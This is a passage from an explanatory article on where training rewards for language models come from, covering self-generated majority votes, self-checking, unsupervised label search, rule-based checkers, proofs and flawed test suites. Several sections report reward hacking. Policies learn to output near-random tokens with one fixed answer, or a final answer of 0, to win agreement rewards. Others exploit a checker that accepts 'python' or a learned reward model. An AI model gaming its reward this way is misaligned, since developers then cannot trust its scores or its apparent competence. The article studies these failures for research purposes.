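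The same applies to factual errors. A rater who knows that knuckle cracking does not cause arthritis can help only if some of the answers say so. If the correct answers are also always the longer ones, the reward model may learn to prefer longer answers instead of correct ones. So besides an independent rater, the comparisons need correct and incorrect claims in both long and short answers, and in both well-written and clumsy ones.

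## Models that reward themselves

A developer with no independent rater can compute rewards from the policy's own answers or judgements. The same network is then both policy and judge, so whatever leads it to a wrong answer can also lead it to approve that answer. Training on these rewards still raised accuracy in several experiments, at first by about as much as training on correct labels, but the gains later stopped or reversed.

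### Majority-vote training

The most widely studied self-generated reward is agreement with the policy's own majority answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, and Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), developed nearly the same procedure at about the same time. Each training step works as follows:

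1. The policy writes many answers to each question in a small batch. Shafayat's team used 32 answers to each of 16 mathematics problems.
2. A program extracts the final result from every answer and counts how often each result occurs.
3. The program treats the commonest result as correct.
4. Answers that give this result earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy once, and the changed policy votes afresh in the next step.

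Nobody checks whether the majority is right. For a question with two options, suppose that each answer is independently right with probability p. The chance that a majority of N answers is right, for odd N, is

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula and notes that the result tends to 1 as N grows if p is above 0.5. By the same formula, it tends to 0 if p is below 0.5.

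### One hundred questions

For example, a policy might answer 100 questions with two options each, with a 0.6 probability of being right on 70 of them and a 0.4 probability on the other 30. Its starting accuracy would be 54%. Voting reinforces the answer the policy already favors on each question.

| Method | 70 easier questions | 30 harder questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, before training | 60% | 40% | 54% |
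| Majority of 15 answers | 79% | 21% | 61.5% |
| Majority of 101 answers | 98% | 2% | 69% |
| One answer, after many small updates | Near 100% | Near 0% | Near 70% |

Training on these votes raises the policy's accuracy from 54% towards 70%. Learning then stops because every vote is unanimous, so all the answers to a question earn the same reward. The gain comes entirely from questions on which the policy already favoured the correct answer. Average accuracy rises even though the policy gets worse on the 30 harder questions, which it now almost always answers incorrectly.

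The size of the updates also matters, because small updates let many votes average out. If the policy trained fully on its first vote of 15, one unlucky majority could permanently fix its answer to a question. Accuracy would end near 61.5%, with about 15 of the easier questions answered wrongly and 6 of the harder ones answered correctly by luck.

The vote counts do not distinguish the harder questions from the easier ones, because a typical split is nine to six on all 100 questions. The majority typically favours the right answer on the easier questions and the wrong answer on the harder ones.

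Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for this two-option case. Let B be 1 if the policy's more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that the sampled majority differs from that more probable answer. The chance that the majority label is wrong is then

$$U = B + (1-2B)V.$$

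With 15 votes, V is 0.21 on every question in the example, so U is 0.21 on the easier questions and 0.79 on the harder ones. More samples reduce V but not B, much as more raters reduce random error but not the bias they share. The paper concludes that B generally can't be identified without outside supervision. Its proposed training method makes the policy more cautious where votes are close, which limits only the damage from V.

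### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that shifts a model's probabilities towards answers with a higher self-reward. Self-reward is a score the model computes for its own answers, such as their log-probability or their agreement with the majority. The sharpening mechanism is the further claim that the answers with the highest self-reward are also the best ones, which can be true for some questions but not others.

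When it does hold, the model has what Huang and colleagues call hidden knowledge. It would score a good answer highly, but finding that answer among all possible ones takes a lot of computation. Training can make such answers easier to produce.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where majority-vote training leads. If p is the current probability of the majority answer, the formula for the tuned policy gives

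$$p_{\text{tuned}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With β at 0.5, the probability of a majority answer rises from 0.6 to 0.92, whether the answer is right or wrong. He et al. prove that repeated updates drive this probability to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more probable. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proposition.

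He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using the answer's average log-probability per token as the reward. On 22 of the problems, the model only became more confident in its initial preference, right or wrong. On the other three, its most likely answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

### Gains larger than the theory predicts

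In *TTRL*, Zuo and colleagues trained models on each test's questions without the answers, using 64 votes per question. The table shows the average accuracy of a single answer before and after training. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of competition-style problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
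| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The gains in mathematics are large, but Qwen models also improve with rewards unrelated to correctness, so their gains are weak evidence that self-reward works. Some of the improvement may come from shorter answers in the expected format. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the average answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, in a set-up that cut answers off at 3,072.

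The trained models did better than the starting model's majority vote. On AMC, single answers from the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model were more accurate than the starting model's 16-answer majority vote by over 20 points. In the worked example, single answers also end above the starting vote, at 70% against 61.5%, because repeated voting averages out the chance errors in any one vote. A gap of 20 points is harder to explain that way, and suggests that training on some questions helped with others.

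Zuo and colleagues suggest another reason why wrong majorities did so little harm. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The answers were so scattered that most wrong ones also differed from the wrong majority label, so they correctly received a reward of 0. They call this a "lucky hit". It can't happen when a question has only two possible answers, because a wrong label then makes every reward wrong.

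When the majority result is wrong, however, a high share of correct rewards does not improve the model's answers to that question. Suppose that 17% of the answers give the wrong majority result, 10% give the right one, and the rest are scattered among other wrong results. Then 73% of the rewards are correct, but training makes only the wrong majority result more probable, and the right result becomes less likely relative to it. The benefit of training has to come from other questions.

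Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how much questions affect one another in reinforcement learning. Each question contributes a direction in which to change the weights, and the algorithm adds up the directions for a whole batch. On the two Qwen3 models measured, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect unless many wrong labels push the weights the same way.

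Wilson and colleagues compared directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They corrected the cosines for noise from sampling a limited number of questions.

| Reward, on the same answers from Qwen3-1.7B | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the update from correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
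| Correct labels, 20% flipped according to answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, 31% flipped according to answer length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

(The true cosine can't exceed 1, but its estimate can.) Random flips had little effect on the update, while the same number of flips following one rule pulled it far off course. The majority's errors behaved like the random flips because most were specific to individual problems. This is the same distinction between random and systematic error, applied across questions instead of raters.

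It also explains how training can repair some wrong majorities. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on another. Of 66 hard test problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 training steps, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. In the worked example, training on the 70 easier questions could likewise correct the answers to some of the 30 harder ones that resemble them, so the 70% ceiling holds only if training on one question doesn't affect the answers to others.

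Training with correct labels still worked better than training with majority-vote rewards. On all of MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of single answers by 26.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for majority-vote rewards, and the accuracy of a 64-answer majority vote by 9.9 points, compared with 2.6. Most of the gain from self-training came from making single answers match majority votes that were already correct before training.

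All these measurements come from mathematics, where errors on different problems may have little in common. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail where errors recur across questions, as with widely held misconceptions, but they did not test this.

### From agreement to collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three problem sets and tested it on other competition problems. At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's starting accuracy with all three sets. With two of them, it matched the best results from training on correct answers. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, it reached 75% of the final accuracy achieved with correct answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply as the self-generated reward jumped.

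The policy had learned to write a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree with the majority. Training on correct labels does not have this flaw, because one answer can't be right for every problem.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a stranger version of the collapse. A Qwen model trained on science questions calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a problem about a spinning wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because the reward depended only on agreement.

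He et al. found the same rise and fall with five self-generated rewards, although the failures differed. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade. Tuning the settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct labels, which suggests that the timing of the collapse depends largely on how much a model already gets right.

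Small training sets avoided the collapse. With 32 or 128 problems, the model settled on one answer to each problem and stopped changing, while runs with 512 or more went on to exploit the reward. He and colleagues also chose 32 problems on which the model's initial majority answer was nearly always wrong. Training locked in the wrong answers, but accuracy on two competition tests still rose. This agrees with Wilson and colleagues' finding that training can have useful effects on other questions even when the labels are not useful.

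Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent collapse:

- Shafayat and colleagues stopped training when accuracy peaked on a held-out 1% of the problems. This worked well, but it requires correct answers for that 1%.
- They also took the majority labels from the frozen starting model, so that the policy could not change its own targets. Training became stable and did about as well. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that such labels delivered far less of the useful update than fresh votes did.
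- Training on only the easiest third of DAPO, chosen by how large the majority was, greatly delayed the decline.
- *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares votes on a question with votes on a reworded version. On three Qwen models, the accuracy of these votes stayed stable while that of ordinary majority votes fell sharply.
- *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions and also uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers.

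Apart from the held-out answers, these methods all rely on the model's own consistency. They can stop a policy from answering 0 to every question, but they would not catch a misconception that leads the model to give the same wrong answer in a large majority of samples, even when the question is reworded.

### When checking is easier than answering

Voting makes crude use of a model's knowledge because it only counts the answers the model wrote. A model can also judge answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI experiments of 2022 used a language model to choose between answers according to written principles. In 2023, Google researchers studying AI feedback reported that a policy could improve on its supervised starting point when the labelling model was the same size as the policy, or even the same checkpoint. A labeller with no additional knowledge could still help, since comparing two summaries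 is a different task from writing one.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) studies this difference as the generation–verification gap. The gap is the improvement that a model gets by filtering or reweighting its answers according to its own assessment of them. For a simple accept-or-reject check, let a be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers the model accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then

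$$\text{gap} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f} - a.$$

The gap is positive exactly when t is larger than f. Suppose 54% of a model's answers are right, and the model accepts 80% of the right ones (t) and 40% of the wrong ones (f). About 70% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 16 points. Training on the accepted answers could then teach the model something its single answers did not reflect.

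Measured gaps are often small. On school mathematics problems, *Mind the Gap* reports relative gaps between −6.1% and 7.5% for seven Qwen-1.5 models with one type of check. The gap was positive for the 7-billion-parameter model, negative at 14 and 32 billion, and positive again at 72 billion, so larger models were not reliably better at checking themselves. Checks that included written reasoning gave gaps below 4%, but the gaps were positive for every model except the smallest.

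Some tasks suit self-checking much better. In the Countdown puzzle, finding a way to combine given numbers to reach a target can take a long search, but checking a solution takes only a few sums. He et al. rewarded Qwen models according to their own verdicts on their solutions, which worked much better than rewarding confidence. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Around step 200, the policy found incorrect solutions that its own check wrongly accepted, and the accuracy of its verdicts dipped before recovering. The corresponding base model learned with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt.

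Even when the average gap is positive, checking can lower accuracy on some questions. If a model gives the right answer to the knuckle question 30% of the time and the arthritis answer otherwise, and accepts the right answer 30% of the time but the arthritis answer 70% of the time, only 16% of the accepted answers are right, down from 30% before checking. Self-checking corrects an error only if the check does not repeat the mistake that produced it. In Countdown, the search and the arithmetic can go wrong separately, but with a false belief about medicine, the model may draw on the same memory to write the answer and to check it.

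### A reward model without human labels

The best evidence for the optimists comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method looks for labels that fit together. It gives a pretrained model many claims and searches for a set of true-or-false labels D that maximises

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled claims}) - I(D).$$

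The sum is high if the model can predict each label yᵢ for its claim xᵢ from all the other labels, as it could if they all followed one idea familiar to the model, such as truth. The second term, I(D), counts contradictions, for example when two different answers to the same arithmetic problem are both labelled correct. Without this term, giving every claim the same label can score well. The weight α balances the two terms. The search starts from a few random labels, then adds or revises them one at a time.

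Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels. The table compares this with fine-tuning on labels from other sources. On Alpaca, the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two answers, and a choice counts as correct if it matches the majority of four human judgements.

| Task | Model's own labels | Benchmark or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
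| *TruthfulQA* claims | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| School mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Alpaca preferences | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Which blog post a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

Without fine-tuning or labelled examples, the pretrained models were often no better than chance on the first three tasks, even with a highly optimised prompt. Lin and colleagues wrote the *TruthfulQA* questions to bring out common misconceptions, so a model that readily repeats a misconception can apparently still sort true claims from false ones when it evaluates them together. On the blog posts, human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so training on their labels would have limited the model's accuracy.

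The results are uncertain because Llama's training data may have included the answers to *TruthfulQA*, which had been public since 2021. Wen and colleagues could not inspect the data to check. They did rule out simple tolerance of noise as an explanation, since random errors at the same rate gave much worse results.

To train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, the team also built a reward model without human preference labels. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. After reinforcement learning, the assistant scored about the same on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus gave the scores, so a mistake common to Anthropic's models might not have lowered either assistant's score.

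*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to moral judgements. A reward model trained on the resulting labels was 71.3 to 75.4% accurate, close to one trained on human labels.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that their method could not solve. They asked the model which of two poems was better, without telling it that they preferred any poem that mentioned the sun. The model's labels were no better than random guesses, because its criteria for a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. Self-generated labels can elicit only concepts that the model already has and that the task description points to.

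A misconception is a harder case than an unknown preference, because the model would label it confidently. The search gives higher scores to labels that predict one another, whether or not they are true. If a model has learned a set of mutually supporting false claims, such as those of a popular but mistaken theory of health, labelling them all true could score higher than labelling them correctly. Neither the score nor the model's self-consistency would reveal the mistake.

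## Rewards checked by programs and proofs

A verifiable reward, unlike a self-generated one, comes from a program that checks the answer against something outside the policy, such as an answer key, a set of tests or the rules of logic. The program has no pretrained weights, so its mistakes don't necessarily match the base model's. But people or language models write the answer keys, tests and formal statements, and these can reintroduce shared errors.

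### How the checks work

For a mathematics question, the policy puts its final result in a fixed place, such as a marked box. A program extracts the result, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, regardless of the working.

For a programming task, a computer runs the policy's code on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones.

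The policy writes a formal proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The kernel needs only a formal statement of what the policy has to prove, not an answer key.

The kernel will not accept a proof of a false theorem, no matter how many web pages repeat the theorem. The score does not rise with the base model's probability for an answer, so it has no λ term in the earlier notation. These programs' mistakes often concern the form of an answer. For example, a program that compares text may reject 0.5 because the reference answer is 1/2. That error is unrelated to any misconception in the training data.

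Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such mistakes. If a checker accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, and these errors are otherwise random, a right answer scores higher than a wrong one by an average of

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones reduces the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.6. Tuning then moves the model in the same direction, but more slowly, or less far under a KL penalty. In one experiment that the survey covers, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions.

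Errors that the policy can learn to trigger do much more damage. On a set of arithmetic tasks, a policy trained with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. That error does not come from pretraining text either, so a checker that is independent of the base model can still be a bad reward.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, did much to popularise verifiable rewards. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, using reinforcement learning without instruction tuning or preference labels. The reward gave equal weight to two rule-based checks, one for whether the answer was right and one for whether the reasoning appeared between the required tags.

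R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

A positive Aᵢ makes answer i more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. Considering only the accuracy reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, it gets about +3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, they earn the same reward and the group provides no signal. The checker can therefore reinforce only right answers that the policy already writes occasionally.

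The KL penalty constrained the policy only weakly, because its coefficient was 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning: policies exploit the reward model to raise their scores without doing what the developer wanted. Retraining the reward models would also have required more computation and complicated the process. Neither reason concerns errors inherited from a base model, but replacing the reward model with rules also removes one place where those errors can enter.

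R1-Zero's single-answer accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. DeepSeek removed pretraining text that overlapped with test questions but acknowledges that its filter could miss paraphrases. China's 2024 national high-school olympiad is a better check because it postdates the base model's training data. R1-Zero scored 88.1% there, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary assistant built from the same base model.

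DeepSeek notes that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model could already generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. It does not claim that the rules taught the model mathematics.

### Where DeepSeek still used preferences

R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning, another round of rule-based training and a final round of 1,700 steps that also covered general requests. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of those steps.

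The reward model for helpfulness reintroduced several of the links described in earlier sections. It had the same architecture as R1 and learned from 66,000 preference pairs labelled by DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. The team kept only pairs with a clear average preference and matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset. These steps reduce random error and biases related to answer position and length, but not DeepSeek-V3's other systematic errors.

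DeepSeek kept this stage short because longer training led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming competition problems fell.

### Proof instead of an answer key

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning data because their correctness was hard to determine. Formal proof can avoid this problem and can also replace the answer key for ordinary questions.

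*JURY-RL* (2026) adds formal proof to majority-vote training. The policy proposes an answer by voting, but that answer must also have a proof that passes Lean's check. A wrong majority answer should therefore fail unless the proof addresses the wrong statement. Gupta and Joshi report that, for three models, this method did about as well as training on the correct answers. For example, one model averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, against 35.56 when trained on the correct answers.

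### Gains from rewards without information

A model can improve when trained with a verifier without learning anything from the verifier's scores. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that some models improved when rewarded at random or for incorrect answers. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with such rewards, and the gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025.

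If rewards are random, right and wrong answers have the same average score, and the formula for the tuned policy predicts no change. The paper's explanation was clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 1.2 times the old value, a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches it at 0.024, but a token at 0.9 can't reach it because its limit would be 1.08, and probabilities can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore restrains increases for rare tokens more than for common ones. Random updates could then strengthen habits the model already has, such as the code-like reasoning that Qwen uses for mathematics.

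*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against this explanation, concluding that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over tokens. Gupta and Joshi report that the paper also found gains in models other than Qwen and judged the bias from clipping too small to act as a learning signal.

A simpler possibility is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random and incorrect rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

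Contamination probably does not explain every case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on sequences of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The paper interprets this to mean that the prompt can elicit useful behaviour the model already has, which some random updates happen to reinforce.

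A researcher can attribute a gain to the verifier only after comparing it with the gain from uninformative rewards. On MATH-500, Qwen gained only about 8 points more from correct rewards than from random ones. Correct rewards mattered much more on the fresh arithmetic problems, where the trained Qwen model could surpass the best of 16 answers from before training. The Llama model did not do this even with correct rewards.

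A pass-or-fail verdict contains at most one bit of information, so the policy must produce nearly all of a solution itself. That bit can still correct a misconception if the policy has also learned the right answer.

### When the checker repeats one mistake

In one experiment in the survey, researchers replaced some or all of the correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model had written. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the answers replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. A statistical correction for noisy rewards failed even when it used the true error rate, because it assumes that errors do not depend on the question. The loss at 100% was small partly because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. The small loss may also be another sign that much of the usual gain does not depend on correct labels.

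In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) worked out the conditions under which training spreads a mistake that a checker makes on many prompts. If the checker accepts both a right and a wrong answer, the formula for the tuned policy leaves their relative odds unchanged. Actual training can change those odds because all prompts share one set of weights.

Their argument has a simple form in a simplified case. Suppose the checker accepts the same wrong answer on a share u of prompts, and the policy gives that answer the same probability on every prompt. Let V be the share of all the policy's answers that the checker accepts. Since training compares each reward with the average, the wrong answer receives 1 − V where the checker accepts it and −V where the checker rejects it. Through the shared weights, both effects reach every prompt, and the overall push is

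$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V.$$

If the checker accepts a wrong answer on 40% of prompts and the policy's pass rate is 30%, training makes the mistake more common. Once the pass rate reaches 60%, training makes it rarer. If the checker accepts the mistake on only one prompt, training soon suppresses it because the checker rejects it on all the others.

Real policies write the wrong answer more often on some prompts than on others. If a policy writes it mostly on prompts where the checker accepts it, training will reinforce it more than u indicates. The reinforcement therefore depends on how much the checker's mistakes overlap with the model's. The formula also covers only one of several effects of shared weights, and others can be about as large.

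Li and colleagues tested this with a network of about 100,000 parameters that learned to multiply single digits. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each of 64 prompts. They varied how many prompts had the same wrong answer while keeping the total number of errors fixed. Before training, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong.

| Wrong answer accepted on | Wrong share of accepted answers after training | Accuracy after training |
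|---|---|---|
| 1 of 64 prompts | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| All 64 prompts | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The 16.0% is an average of ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, so it is weak evidence of amplification. Larger update steps and sampled GRPO gave a clear increase. When each prompt had its own copy of the network, the number of prompts with the same wrong answer no longer mattered, which confirms that the effect depends on shared weights.

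The team then compared two repairs to a checker that made both kinds of mistake. One repair removed the wrong answer that the checker accepted on every prompt, and the other removed an equal number of mistakes, each specific to one prompt. Accuracy was 8 points higher with the first repair than with the second at the standard step size, and 38 points higher at a larger one. The checker's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it would not have revealed the difference. Nobody has yet tested whether the result holds for a full-sized language model, whose repeated mistakes may have a common cause but differ in wording.

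### Tests that were wrong

Test suites are often wrong, even in carefully reviewed collections. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems from public code repositories. A model receives a description of a fault and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. Three engineers reviewed each problem before the collection's release in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the problem description did not specify. One set of tests imported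 a function called "get_annotation", so any solution that used another name failed.

These mistakes are correlated with the pretraining text. The tests came from the same public repositories that developers use for training, and every model OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an unmentioned parameter called "edit_only", and in its reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. As a training reward, such a test would favour solutions that resemble the repository over equally correct alternatives, much as the λ term favours familiar text.

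OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder collection, but had withdrawn that recommendation by July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passes 80.3% of the tasks must pass at least 56 broken ones if 200 are broken, or 105 if 249 are. It might pass them because the tests are incomplete, because it guesses correctly, or because it remembers the solutions.

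The human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was that the tests accept incomplete fixes, while the agents judged this to be the main fault in only 4.1%. This was the largest difference between the two reviews, and it matters for training because such tests can reward wrong code.

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro are used to evaluate finished models, but developers also train on similar problems. DeepSeek's data included 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub, each with unit tests. Mathematics checkers also make many errors, though usually by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

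### When a language model writes the check

A program can run a test correctly even if the test contains a language model's mistake. Suppose a model has learned that every fourth year is a leap year, without the exception for most century years. It writes code that treats 1900 as a leap year, and a test that expects this result. The code passes the test, so the reward reinforces the error.

DeepSeek used an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write test cases for thousands of competition problems and checked them against solutions with known verdicts. It discarded tests that correct submissions failed, then selected tests that exposed faults in incorrect ones. The verdicts are evidence from outside the model, but the tests could still miss a mistake that the model failed to account for and that none of the collected submissions contained. Tests written without such checking can be unreliable.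 In one study of automatic repairs to test suites, 61.9% of the tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Formal proof has the same weakness when a question is translated into a formal statement. Lean's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0. A translator who overlooks this can produce a provable statement that is false in ordinary arithmetic. If the model that answered the question also translates it, it may misread the question the same way both times.

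According to Gupta and Joshi, the method in *JURY-RL* had a precision of 84.5%, so roughly one accepted answer in six was wrong. An audit of five Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, of which the auditors proved 398 mechanically. The findings included statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove.

For open-ended tasks, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model marks as met or not met. Splitting the judgement into smaller questions can make it easier to audit, but the model still makes errors on those questions. In a medical experiment, the share of newly credited criteria that were unmet grew from 39% to 65% as training continued under a weak judge. This trend did not appear under a stronger judge. Even with the stronger judge, judges that did not use the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so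 the rubric had left out things that affected their preferences.

### What a program cannot check

A final-answer check cannot detect faulty reasoning that reaches the right result. Tests cannot detect that code fails a requirement nobody wrote down, such as protection against an unusual attack. No program can determine which values an answer should favour unless someone has specified them.

Facts about the world can look more verifiable than they are. DeepSeek's data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, a few of them on health and medicine. A program can easily check whether the chosen option matches the answer key, but the reward is only as accurate as the key. If a key listed arthritis as a consequence of knuckle cracking, the program would reward every answer that repeated this misconception.

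Training on checkable tasks might still improve answers to other questions, for instance by making the model reconsider its first answer. *DeepSeek-R1* gives some indirect evidence. The table shows scores before and after R1's two rounds of reinforcement learning, with supervised fine-tuning between them. SimpleQA tests knowledge of little-known facts, while AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard use a language model to compare answers to general requests.

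| Test | Rule-based round | Final round, with preference rewards |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| SimpleQA | 17.8 → 28.2 | 24.9 → 30.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

The rule-based round greatly improved performance in mathematics but had mixed effects on general requests. It may have raised the SimpleQA score by restoring knowledge that the earlier fine-tuning had made harder to retrieve, rather than by transfer, since R1-Zero had already scored 30.3. None of these tests targets common misconceptions.

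The large gains on general requests came in the final round and are the hardest to interpret. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the preference pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format, and GPT-4 Turbo graded the finished model on ArenaHard, so any preference the two judges share would raise both the reward and the test score.

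## Outcomes in the world and small sets of trusted labels

Programs can check an answer only if someone can write down the rule or the answer key in advance. In medicine, politics or everyday advice, a correction has to come from evidence, such as a later event, a measurement, or an expert who has looked something up.

### A test of independence

One way to sort such sources is to ask whether each would still be accurate if the training text had been wrong. Suppose every web page had said that knuckle cracking protects the joints. X-rays of people's hands would look the same, so they pass this test. Votes from raters who check nothing fail it, because most raters would have read those pages and many would vote differently.

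A source that passes can still be wrong. A badly adjusted X-ray machine gives misleading pictures, but there is no reason to expect its mistakes to match the base model's, so comparing the two can expose errors in either.

| Source | What it can correct | Delay and cost | How dependence can return |
|---|---|---|---|
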